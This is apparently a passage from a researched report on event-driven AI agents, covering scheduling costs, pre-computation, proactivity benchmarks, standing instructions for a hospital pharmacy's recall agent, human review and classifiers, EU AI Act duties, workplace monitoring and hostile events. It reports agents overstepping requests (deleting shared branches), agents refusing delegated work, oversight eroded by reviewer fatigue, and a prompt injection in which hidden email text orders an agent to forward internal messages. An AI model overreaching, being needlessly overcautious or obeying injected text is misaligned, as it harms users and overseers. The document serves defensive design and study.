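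If the provider could run 50 agents at once, all 1,000 runs would take two hours, and the average hospital would wait 63 minutes for its briefing. That may be too slow for a hospital with the recalled batch on its wards. If 100 hospitals stock the medicine and their runs go first, they would wait an average of nine minutes. The average for the other 900 would rise to 69 minutes, but they have none of the medicine to remove. Checking the stock lists before starting any agent would be better still, because it would make those 900 runs unnecessary.

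Schedules cause peaks too. If 1,000 hourly monitors all run on the hour, they send 1,000 requests at once and none for the next 59 minutes. Spreading the starting times evenly gives one request every 3.6 seconds. The monitors still check each page every hour and send no extra requests.

### Priority, deferral and spending limits

Background agents also compete for computing power with people who have typed a question and are waiting for the answer. Priority should depend on how much harm a delay would do, and keeping a person waiting is only one source of harm. If a system always served waiting people first and ran background work in the gaps, a question about the canteen menu could delay a recall briefing, which matters more.

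Low-priority work also needs a latest starting time, or it may never run. If a stock report is due at 8:00 and takes half an hour, the software should raise its priority as 7:30 approaches.

OpenAI introduced batch processing in April 2024 and Anthropic in October 2024, both at half the normal price for requests that could wait up to 24 hours. This suits a weekly summary of trade news. It suits agents less well, because an agent needs the result of one model call before it can make the next, so a run of ten calls could take ten days. The discount works for single-step checks, but once a comparison has cut their cost to $4.80 a day, halving the price saves only $2.40.

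A spending cap prevents a surprise bill, but it can stop an agent when it has the most to do. If the hospital group caps its spending at $50 a day, a normal day costs $47.20 and leaves enough for one extra run. A contamination scare that called for 60 runs would exhaust the cap about a third of the way through. The group could reserve part of the budget for the regulator's notices, cut off trade news first and alert a person before the money runs out. Limits on the number of runs have the same weakness. ChatGPT's limit of 30 event-started tasks an hour is ample for an ordinary mailbox, but a busy hour could exceed it.

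### Preparing before the event

Agents can also do some work before an event, when computing power is cheaper or nobody else needs it. *Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025) gave this idea its current name. A model often has the background material long before it gets a question, as when a coding agent already has the program's code. In the paper's method, the model receives only this material during idle time, works out things that might be useful and writes them down. When the question arrives, it reads those notes and needs less reasoning to answer.

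To test this, Lin and colleagues took school-level word problems and problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and split each into a background part and a final question. With prepared notes, the models reached the same accuracy with about a fifth as many tokens after the question arrived. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on the school problems and 18% on the AIME. But OpenAI's o1 gained little, and on the school problems, models that could reason at length after the question did slightly better without the notes. Lin and colleagues suspect that irrelevant material in the notes distracted the models. The notes helped more when the question was easier to predict from the background.

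When ten questions shared the same background, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5. This figure assumes that tokens cost ten times as much when someone is waiting, a ratio that strongly affects how much preparation is worthwhile. For example, if preparation cuts the tokens needed at question time from 5,000 to 1,000, it is worth using up to 40,000 idle tokens to prepare when urgent tokens cost ten times as much. If idle tokens are instead half price, as with a batch discount, the limit is 8,000, and with no discount it is 4,000. If there is only a 25% chance that the question will come, each limit falls to a quarter of its value.

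The pharmacy can avoid much of this risk because its agent will need the same background information for any recall. Overnight, the agent could match every product in stock to its ingredients, alternative brand names and batch numbers. When notice 118 appears, the agent would only need to look up the antibiotic. Preparing a shortage plan for one particular antibiotic would be much more speculative.

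### Predicting the next request

Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipate and Learn*, built an agent called ProAct that tries to predict what a person will ask next. After each reply, it proposes up to three likely needs from the conversation and its memory, and can add topics where its memory is outdated or incomplete. It scores each need from 0 to 100 on relevance, timeliness, how much it still has to find out, and how much the result would add to its memory. If a need averages at least 60, ProAct gathers the missing information and writes a short note with its sources. It can show the note at once, save it for a later reply or store it silently.

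In one example, a user schedules a project review for the next morning. ProAct predicts that the user will need slides, scores this need 95, 80, 90 and 95, and prepares the material because the average is 90.

Hu and colleagues tested ProAct on 200 invented scenarios in 40 subject areas. Each scenario has a sheet of fictional facts and a list of things the user will want to know. A simulated user asks about the items on the list in order, skipping any that the agent has already covered.

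| Average per scenario | No idle work | Idle work without predictions | ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns until all essential needs are met | 8.1 | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| Questions the user has to ask | 9.1 | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| Unsupported claims | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| Extra tokens | 0 | 69,800 | 111,800 |

Idle work without predictions achieved almost nothing, although it used more than half as many extra tokens as ProAct. ProAct spent about 105,000 tokens for each question it saved the user. That might cost ten cents with a cheap model, which could be worthwhile for a busy professional. Increasing the search budget had diminishing returns. Raising it from 4 to 16 increased the share of predictable needs that ProAct anticipated from 25% to 43%, but beyond a certain point the conversations got no shorter.

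Another comparison suggests that prediction may not account for all of the improvement. Hu and colleagues adapted the decision prompt from Lu's early benchmark and gave the model the full fact sheet. The resulting agent needed just 7.1 turns, even though it anticipated only 32 of 1,572 predictable needs, compared with ProAct's 703. Perhaps it gave fuller answers. The scenarios also favour prediction, because Hu and colleagues designed them so that some needs follow naturally from others. Real events are less predictable, and a pharmacist who asks about one recall may never ask about it again.

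### A test of agents' scheduling

An agent that prepares work in advance has to decide when to do it, because even excellent work can get in the way if it's done at the wrong time. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do, et al., 2026) calls this *temporal allocation*, the ability to spread computing over time according to what resources are available and when the results are needed. The paper distinguishes it from task capability (finding useful work and doing it correctly) and from trust (the user's confidence in the agent and willingness to rely on it).

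Oh and colleagues' test, Proactivity-Gym, has ten scenarios that each cover seven to ten simulated days. The agent works with simulated messages, calendars and files, and a simulated user responds to it. Each scenario has three versions of the user, who differ in how much they let the agent do without asking. Oh and colleagues paired each of nine models with up to three agent programs (OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex), for a total of 23 combinations. They ran each combination 90 times, with the models' extended reasoning turned off.

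Each scenario contains one scheduling conflict. In one, the user wants to buy a computer screen and has 20 minutes free on Tuesday morning. Reviewing the purchase takes 10 minutes and discussing the warranty takes 20, so there isn't time for both. Orders close at noon, but the user can add the warranty at any time in the next 30 days. The agent has to discover the conflict itself. It passes if it raises the purchase now and explicitly puts off the warranty, and fails if it doesn't mention the warranty.

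Claude Opus 5 passed 51.7% of runs on average, and every other model averaged under 20%. The agent program made a large difference. Opus 5 passed 62.2% of runs with OpenClaw and 41.1% with Claude Code, while GPT-5.6 Sol passed 25.6% with OpenClaw and 10.0% with Codex. Turning on GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning in Codex raised its score only to 17.2%, even at the highest setting.

Across all combinations, agents dealt with the urgent task in 44% of runs but explicitly postponed the other in only 11%. Many of the failures therefore involved an agent that chose correctly but never mentioned the task it had left, so the low scores don't show that agents usually choose the wrong task. The omission is still a fault, because a postponed task that nobody has recorded may never get done.

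The scores are also less precise than they would be with 90 different conflicts, because the 90 runs per combination contain only ten. Two language models judged every run, and one accepted the urgent choice in 57% of cases and the other in 31%. They agreed on 90% of the final verdicts, but because both gave nearly every run a failing verdict, they would have agreed on about 82% by chance. These problems are too small to explain the gap between Opus 5 and the other models, but they make the order of the weaker models unreliable.

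The pharmacy could keep a running list of pending tasks, like the one in PM-Bench, and add each task's deadline and expected duration so that ordinary software can start it in time. The model would still have to understand the notice to estimate the deadlines.

### What people would accept

Oh and colleagues also asked 30 people to judge 14 written scenarios. The participants were eight undergraduates, 16 graduate students and six working professionals, all of whom used language models at least four days a week.

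Three of the scenarios concerned timing. In one, a person has ten points left in the day's allowance for an AI service and needs eight to finish a job application. The agent could use six now to write up the person's work history for a different application, or do it overnight after the allowance renews. In 26.7% of cases across the three scenarios, participants would accept correct help that competed with their current work. They would accept help prepared overnight in 97.8% of cases, even though it contained mistakes, and were willing to spend an average of 20 minutes correcting them the next day.

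The striking contrast is partly a result of how the scenarios were designed, because immediate help used up something the person needed for a deadline, while overnight help took nothing from current work. In a milder comparison, where immediate help threatened no deadline and needed only ten minutes of review, participants still preferred to wait in 64.4% of cases. One participant who preferred immediate help pointed out that nobody can correct an agent overnight if it goes in the wrong direction.

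This supports preparing routine work overnight, such as matching products with ingredients, for the pharmacist to read in the morning. It does not apply to a recall, where waiting until morning could harm a patient.

### Trust after an unwanted action

In Proactivity-Gym, models matched the user's wishes about intervention depth, or how far an agent goes by itself, in only 39% to 52% of tasks. They were often too cautious. When the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking, 77% of tasks ended with no valid attempt to act, and the figure was 46% even for Opus 5.

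The 30 participants read week-long records of agents whose work was always correct but who sometimes ignored instructions about asking first, and rated their trust in the agents from 1 to 5. Trust fell by 1.86 points on average when an agent that had followed the instructions broke them, but rose by only 1.27 when an agent went back to following them. In a sequence where the agent obeyed, disobeyed and obeyed again, trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the last action as highly appropriate.

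Participants were more forgiving of an agent that asked too often than of one that acted without permission. When the user required approval, 68.3% of choices favoured an agent that asked first but left something out over one that did the whole task without permission. When the user had delegated the task, only 15.0% favoured an agent that went ahead as instructed but left something out over one that asked anyway and did the whole task.

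The trust ratings that language models gave in Proactivity-Gym largely failed to reflect this. They followed the quality of the work much more closely than whether the agent had respected the user's wishes. A developer who tunes an agent to score well with such a judge could therefore produce one that people stop trusting. The human study was small, though, and its participants read about an agent for under an hour. People who had depended on one for months might forgive a single lapse more easily or be angrier about it.

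### How much capacity there is

Providers may have less need to ration agents if computing power grows fast enough. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, bases its figure for capacity to run agents on chip sales and an index of how well chips run models. Raw computing capacity grew only 2.6 times over the same year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page, so much of the gain came from chips that run agents better than their raw speed would suggest.

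Demand may be growing even faster. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that the number of tokens people want at current prices was growing about tenfold a year. If that continued while capacity grew 4.6-fold a year, demand would more than double relative to supply each year. Epoch AI calls its demand estimates highly uncertain, and part of the growth may come from models that use more tokens for the same job. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* mentions that some developers saw usage limits and the blocking of third-party tools as signs of a shortage.

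Epoch AI's figures combine all tokens, so they don't show what share comes from agents that start on a schedule or after an event. Providers could measure this share because their software records what started each run. The podcast SuperDataScience attributes the weekly limits that Anthropic introduced in August 2025 to a small fraction of users who ran Claude in the background around the clock. That suggests background work can strain a service even when few users run it, but it doesn't show what share of tokens background work uses.

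The supply of computing power is clearer than the demand. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculate that the chips made over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. The number of monitors this would support depends heavily on how much the model reads in each call. In a May article, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, could produce 20 billion tokens a second with a leading open model if each request contained 8,000 tokens and each answer 1,000. With 128,000-token requests, the same chips could produce only 500 million tokens a second.

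Suppose a billion people each had ten monitors, and a model checked each one hourly. If the checks were short requests, they would take about 14% of those chips' capacity. If each check instead included a long history, they would need more than five times those chips' capacity, or roughly twice the world's whole supply at the time.

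## Authorising and supervising agents that start themselves

A pharmacist who types a question to an agent is there when it starts work and can correct it if it misunderstands her. When notice 118 starts the pharmacy's agent, nobody has asked it for anything that day. Its only authority is a standing instruction that the chief pharmacist wrote months earlier, when she couldn't know which medicine the regulator would recall, how much of it the hospital would have or what a replacement would cost. The instruction therefore has to cover decisions that a person at the keyboard would make as they came up.

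### What a standing instruction should fix

A standing instruction should fix the sources the agent watches, the condition for acting, the actions it may take, how much it may spend, when its authority ends and whom it must tell. The pharmacy's might read:

> Check the national regulator's page of recalls and safety notices every 15 minutes. Act on any notice that concerns a medicine on our stock list, under any brand name, and on any later notice that corrects or withdraws it. If you are unsure whether a notice concerns us, assume that it does. Send a briefing to the pharmacist on duty without asking first. If nobody opens it within 15 minutes, alert the chief pharmacist. If a notice takes stock out of use, draft one replacement order for each affected medicine, covering at most two weeks' normal use and costing at most $2,000. Leave the draft for the pharmacist on duty to check and send.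 Do not send, change or cancel orders, and do not contact suppliers. Spend at most $5 on computing for any one notice. If you reach that limit, mark the briefing as incomplete, send it as it stands and stop. This instruction ends on 30 June. Remind the chief pharmacist two weeks before.

The briefing and the order have different intervention depths. The agent sends the briefing without approval, but it waits for a person to approve the order. A wrong order costs money, and people are slow to trust an agent again after it acts without permission.

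Ordinary software should enforce as much of this as possible. The agent's account in the ordering system should only be able to save drafts, and the system should reject any draft above $2,000. Software can also limit how many runs one notice can trigger, in case of a loop. A program can renew a webhook subscription every half hour, but only the chief pharmacist should extend the agent's authority past its end date. The reminder matters because if the instruction lapses unnoticed, nobody will be watching for recalls.

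Loose wording is risky because a model can wrongly treat a general request as permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a software project. The agent set out to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Partly to stop such mistakes, Anthropic built a classifier, a model that judges each risky action before it runs. It still missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. An instruction to "deal with any recalls" would risk the same error, since a model could treat it as permission to buy replacements.

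People may also permit more when they write rules in advance. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants reviewed an agent's actions one by one, while others wrote rules for it beforehand. Among the first 94 usable submissions, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than reviewing each action did. Only 16 of those participants wrote rules, so the true gap could be from about 10 to 40 points. When the rules referred an overreaching action back to the participant, the participant approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for people who reviewed every action. But the rules had already filtered what those participants saw, so writing them may not have caused this difference in approval rates.

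Approval probably works less well in practice than in the experiment, where each person faced only seven overreaching actions. But someone who judges an actual order has information that the author of a rule lacks. Before turning on her draft instruction, the chief pharmacist could get some of that information by running it on last year's notices and reading the briefings and orders it produces.

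### Notify, question and review

Chase describes three ways an event-driven agent can involve a person. It can *notify* someone of an event it has no authority to handle, such as a contract that needs a signature. It can ask a *question* when it lacks information, such as whether its owner wants to attend a conference. Or it can submit an action for *review*, for the person to approve, edit or explain what to change. The pharmacy's agent would notify the pharmacist of the recall, ask which of two replacement antibiotics the hospital prefers and submit the order for review.

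LangChain first sent these messages through Slack, but unanswered ones piled up and were hard to find again. It replaced them with an "agent inbox", a separate page that lists every open request, like a customer-support queue. The first version sorted requests only by time, so one about an urgent order could have sat below twenty newer, trivial requests. In the Sequoia Capital talk, Chase adds that a person should be able to go back to step 10 of an agent's 100 steps, correct it and let the agent continue from there. Correcting an earlier step doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email at step 50.

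An agent that asks questions also needs someone to answer them. Claude Code's automatic mode asks the user what to do after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, but if it can't ask anyone, it ends the run. If a recall arrived at 3 a.m., the pharmacy could be left without a briefing. The pharmacy should give each question a deadline and a default. For example, if nobody chooses an antibiotic within an hour, the agent could draft both orders and leave the choice for the morning. A run that ends early should also trigger an alert.

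### Whether reviewers can keep up

Suppose the hospital's agents make 200 proposals a day and each takes three minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take ten hours, which is more than one person's working day. A reviewer with an hour would have 18 seconds for each proposal.

The best evidence on how carefully people review agents' requests comes from coding agents. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove carelessness, because 97% of the requests may be harmless. In a more revealing controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was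 about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. People who click through quickly also reach 50 requests sooner, which may explain part of the decline. And Anthropic published the results to support a feature that replaces these requests. But even if people were three times as careful with their own work, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

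*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had turned on automatic approval, in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do, and some involved both. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. When the pharmacy's agent asks for approval, it should therefore describe the effect, such as "order 50 vials for $1,900, which you can cancel until 5 p.m.", rather than the command.

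In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. The study warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of trust. This complicates Chase's argument that human feedback helps an agent learn, because an agent that learns from careless approvals will treat them as evidence that its user wants what it proposes.

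People also change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with use, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the same research as evidence that experienced users also interrupt agents more often, and that oversight therefore changes form rather than disappearing. The Decoder describes the increase in interruptions as small. Someone also has to be watching to interrupt an agent, and an agent triggered by an event at night usually works with no one watching.

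### How to use an hour of review

If the hospital can spare one hour a day, it can review 20 of the 200 proposals. Suppose that 20 proposals, such as payments and messages to outsiders, would be hard to undo, and that the agents get 2% of all proposals wrong.

| Approach | Review time per day | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 10 hours | A person sees every mistake before it takes effect | Attention declines as requests accumulate |
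| Review a random 20 | 1 hour | The results show how often agents are wrong | Nobody sees 90% of the mistakes in time |
| Review the 20 that are hard to undo | 1 hour | The hour goes to the most harmful mistakes | Software may misjudge which actions are harmful |
| Allow only reversible actions | None beforehand | People can correct the agents' mistakes | People must do the other 20 tasks and notice mistakes in time |

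A random sample of proposals is poor protection against mistakes but a good way to track quality over several months. A single week's sample is less informative. If 2% of proposals are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing no mistakes.

Reviewing actions by consequence makes much better use of the hour, provided the software can recognise consequences. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Three draft orders of $1,900 are each under the $2,000 limit, but a pharmacist who approves them separately has spent $5,700. The review page should show related actions together, with a running total.

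Many actions can be reversed only for a while, so limiting agents to reversible actions is less safe than it sounds. If a hospital's agent places an order at 2 a.m. and the wholesaler dispatches it at 6 a.m., the order is final before anyone at the hospital has read about it.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a more general case for asking less often. It argues that a safeguard that asks a person to approve hundreds of actions can be less safe than one that asks about five, because a tired reviewer approves the one malicious action among the hundreds. Its results come from a model of fatigue, not from observing people, but the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is consistent with them.

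An automated reviewer doesn't tire. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw, or 89.0%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding an ordinary reviewer would have raised the total only to 89.6%. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would wrongly block about one of the hospital's 200 proposals a day. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. The pharmacy could have an automated reviewer check every action, and a pharmacist check all orders and a sample of the rest.

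*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests ways to keep human reviewers effective. Employers can rotate people between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and add friction to make approval less automatic. They can also stop people from reviewing work they benefit from approving. For instance, a pharmacist whose bonus depends on filling shortages quickly shouldn't approve the agent's orders. All of these measures take staff time, which reduces what the agent saves.

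### What the reviewer never sees

Chase argues that event-driven agents save people's attention "for when it matters most", because they ask for input only when something is important or they need help. The pharmacy's agent does spare the pharmacist dozens of irrelevant notices. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Plans leave more room for disagreement, so users may reject one without having found a danger, but the difference suggests that people think harder about a few substantial questions than about many small ones.

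*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* takes the opposite view, that agents gradually weaken the oversight they depend on through a feedback loop. It proposes testing, for example, whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. Agents that select their own events create a further problem, because the pharmacist might carefully review every item in her inbox and still supervise only the part of the agent's work that it selected for her.

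An agent can save people attention while hiding what it leaves out, so the dispute depends largely on whether anyone independently checks for omissions. The pharmacy can check against the regulator's own list or review a sample of the notices the agent ignored. No official list exists for an agent that watches the whole web for signs of a shortage, so the hospital needs *planted test events*, which are invented events whose correct response it already knows.

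A test notice should enter the system as early as possible, for instance through a private copy of the regulator's page that the monitor also reads. Giving a fake notice straight to the agent doesn't test the monitor or the decision to wake the agent. The test notices should include difficult cases, such as one that gives only an unfamiliar brand name. The software must keep a hidden mark on each test notice so that no real order goes out, and staff need to learn promptly that it was a test.

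A few passed tests are weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that misses 10% of events would pass 12 monthly tests in a row 28% of the time. It takes 29 consecutive passes to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 10%, and the result applies only to events that resemble the tests. Organisations can test reviewers in the same way by planting mistakes, as Anthropic's study did. If the pharmacist approves a planted draft for ten times the normal quantity, the hospital learns that her review offers less protection than it assumed.

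### Identity for an agent whose user is absent

The ordering system also has to identify who is placing a draft order. The simplest arrangement is to give the agent the chief pharmacist's password or a long-lived access key. The system then can't distinguish her orders from the agent's, and anyone who steals the key can do whatever she can. The agent's access may also end without warning when she changes her password, or continue after she has left the hospital.

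According to Model Context Protocol's August roadmap, the protocol's authorisation assumes that a person approves access in a browser. The roadmap includes a standard way for servers to recognise agents that have their own identity and act for users who aren't present, or that pass narrower authority to other agents. The planned design builds on existing methods such as token exchange, in which an agent trades proof of its identity for a short-lived credential. The credential can name both the agent and the person it acts for, and can permit only certain actions. For the pharmacy, it could allow drafts but not purchases. Another method, Demonstrating Proof of Possession, ties a credential to a secret key held by the agent, so a thief who copies only the credential can't use it.

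Verifying an agent's identity doesn't show whether its action fits the task. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. For example, an agent allowed to draft orders could draft one for every medicine on the stock list, and each request would carry a valid credential.

### Linking the event, the decision and the action

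When something goes wrong, an investigator needs to trace an order back to the event that led to it and the person who authorised it. For notice 118, the record might contain:

| Stage | What the software records |
|---|---|
| Event | Notice 118, posted 9:10, found 9:11, with a copy of its text |
| Authority | Version 3 of the standing instruction, approved by the chief pharmacist on 4 January |
| Wake decision | Start; estimated probability 60%, threshold 10%; name and version of the model |
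| Actions | Stock search at 9:12, briefing at 9:15, draft order for 50 vials at 9:18 |
| Human decision | Pharmacist opened the draft at 9:24, changed 50 vials to 40 and sent the order at 9:31 |

Current logs typically record inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that these aren't enough for high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. An ordinary log would probably omit the authority and the human decision shown in the table above. Without them, an investigator could tell that the hospital bought 40 vials but not whether anyone had considered the quantity.

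The software should also record each decision *not* to start the agent, along with the notice and the estimated probability, so that anyone looking for missed recalls has decisions to sample. Ordinary software should write the log where the agent can't change it. An explanation the agent writes afterwards may be useful, but it is weaker evidence than a record made at the time.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

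The EU AI Act sets rules on human oversight and logging, but only for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes several uses in employment. The pharmacy's agent watches for recalls and drafts stock orders, which doesn't seem to match a listed use, so it is probably not high-risk unless it counts as part of a medical device.

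Adding human review doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's reading of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. The firm also says that under the draft, complex and agentic systems are assessed as a whole. A company therefore couldn't escape the rules by dividing a high-risk agent into small parts that each look harmless.

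According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, detect faults, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, and the measures should match the system's risk, autonomy and context. But an agent that watches day and night is arguably always in use, so a stop button that someone can reach only during office hours may not be enough.

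The design must also enable overseers to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses how difficult this duty is to enforce. A regulator can hardly check an overseer's awareness, but it could count how many deliberately planted mistakes the overseer caught.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system ("deployers" in the Act) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also suspend the system when they have reason to think it poses a serious enough risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page explains that the system itself must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including those that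 help to identify risks. The Act doesn't require the log to connect an event to a wake decision and an action, but an event-driven agent's behaviour would be hard to trace without that connection.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, amended the Act, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, partly because the technical standards that companies can follow to show compliance were late. By October, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it keeps up to date.

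### The people being watched

Watching someone closely used to take another person's time, which limited how many people an organisation could watch. At Parallel's lowest price, an hourly monitor costs about $26 a year. An employer could follow the public posts of 1,000 employees every hour for about $26,000 a year, or once a day for about $1,100. Even if the daily check wrongly flagged only one employee in a thousand, it would cast suspicion on about one person a day.

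Annex III covers systems meant to monitor and evaluate people's performance and behaviour at work, according to the Future of Life Institute. The European Commission warns on its *Employment* page that such monitoring may undermine workers' rights to privacy and data protection. Its examples of high-risk systems include those that run background checks on job applicants, using their social-network history and other online information, and give the employer a risk score or an alert. An event-driven agent could continue the same check after hiring without anyone making a new decision.

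Some listed systems are exempt from the high-risk rules if they pose little risk. The law firm Faegre Drinker explains in *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* that this exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which means evaluating things such as their reliability or behaviour by automated processing of personal data. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before they use a high-risk system at work. But Yusifli argues that the Act's product-safety approach doesn't adequately address the unequal power of employers and workers. An employee who is told about monitoring may have little practical choice but to accept it.

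The records used to supervise an agent can also be used to monitor the people who work with it. The log for notice 118 shows that the pharmacist took seven minutes to check an order. If the hospital built the system to compare how quickly its pharmacists work, a low-risk agent could become a high-risk one. The hospital could reduce this danger by using the times only to investigate incidents and deleting them afterwards, unless a rule requires it to keep them.

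The rules protecting customers and people who speak in public are less specific. A company's monitoring of complaints about itself may fall outside Annex III of the EU's AI Act, in which case the main limit is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR covers personal data even when it is public. An organisation must have a legal basis and a specific purpose, collect only the data that purpose requires, keep it no longer than necessary and usually inform the people concerned. Data that reveals political opinions has stronger protection, unless the person has clearly chosen to make it public. If monitoring is likely to create a high risk to people's rights, the organisation must assess its impact beforehand. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to use the provider's information for that assessment.

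An instruction such as "tell me about anything worrying that our critics post" fits poorly with these rules because it has no clear purpose or natural end. A condition limited to reports of a particular product fault, with an expiry date, is easier to justify. Even a narrow monitor can read a lot about people who never agreed to it. An agent that searches a shared mailbox for recall notices may also process a colleague's sick note, so the pharmacy should give it a separate address that receives only the regulator's messages.

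The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal activity, so it may not cover someone who pays $26 a year to follow a former partner's posts. Laws against stalking and harassment can still apply.

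## Protecting agents from false and hostile events

Anyone whose emails or posts an agent monitors can start that agent. If an agent runs only when a pharmacist asks it a question, an outsider who wants to mislead it has to wait for her to ask, and she will probably read the answer. An event-driven agent starts when the message arrives, so the sender chooses the time as well as the text, and could pick 3 a.m. on a public holiday, when nobody is likely to be watching. If the attempt fails, the sender can try again the next night.

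A message may come from someone other than its apparent sender, or a genuine sender may report something false. The text may contain instructions addressed to the agent, an attack known as *prompt injection*. A flood of events may also use up the agent's budget or its user's attention. These problems need separate defences, because even a perfect check of the sender's identity can't show that the message is true.

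### Forged senders

Signed webhook deliveries stop an outsider from posting a fake recall to the pharmacy's webhook address, as long as the signing secret doesn't leak. If it does, the client can set a new secret under Alexander's draft by renewing the subscription.

A forger may also want to stop genuine notices. On servers that don't require callers to log in, anyone who learns a subscription's identifier and webhook address can cancel the subscription. Alexander therefore requires long random identifiers and advises clients to keep them out of ordinary logs. The pharmacy would do better to use a server that requires a login, since it couldn't tell a cancelled subscription from a week without recalls.

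Email has signatures too, which tie a message to a domain name. They don't help if the forger owns a domain that differs from the regulator's by one letter. Ordinary software should compare the sender's address with a saved list, because a model may miss the changed letter. Even when the address matches, the agent should treat the email only as a reason to check the regulator's site. It should use the web address in its standing instruction and ignore any link in the message.

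### A genuine account with false news

On 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press's Twitter account posted a false report of two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell by about 1% within a few minutes, and the companies in the S&P 500 briefly lost about $136 billion in value. AP and the White House denied the report, and prices recovered within minutes. Programs that trade on the wording of news got much of the blame, although people who read the tweet sold too.

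A check on the sender would have passed, because the tweet did come from AP's account. A signature shows only that someone with the right key sent a message. That person may be mistaken or lying, or may have stolen the key. A list of trusted sources wouldn't have helped either, since AP would be on almost any such list.

Such lists are more useful against rumours from unknown sites, but they can delay true reports. Suppose trade websites report ten of a year's recalls a day before the regulator does, and also publish 40 false rumours. If the pharmacy's monitor accepts only the regulator's notices, it avoids 40 false alarms but detects ten recalls a day late. A list with two levels could shorten that delay without starting a response to each rumour. The regulator's notices could start a response run, while a trade site's report could only make the monitor check the regulator and the manufacturer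 more often for the next day.

### What a second source adds

Suppose that 5% of first reports about contaminated medicines are false. A second outlet that investigates for itself confirms 90% of the true reports and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones:

true and confirmed = 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

false and confirmed = 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

Then only about one in 340 confirmed reports is false. But if the second outlet copies the first outlet half the time, about one in 35 is false. If it always copies, confirmation adds no evidence. Thousands of people shared the AP tweet, but their shares were not evidence that it was true. Checking AP's own news wire, which did not carry the story, would have been far more informative.

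An agent can detect some copying by tracing reports to their origin and counting those with the same origin as one source. This fails when an outlet doesn't name its source. It is safer to look for a different kind of evidence, such as a manufacturer's letter listing the affected batches.

Confirmation also takes time. In 2013, a trader who waited ten minutes avoided selling at the bottom, but if the explosions had been real, waiting would probably have meant selling at a much worse price. In the example above, 10% of the true reports are never confirmed, so an agent that always waits for a second source would never act on them.

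### Text that tries to instruct the agent

A language model reads its instructions and the text of an event as one sequence. Training makes the model more likely to obey the instructions and treat the event as information, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text telling an agent to forward a month of internal messages. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim.

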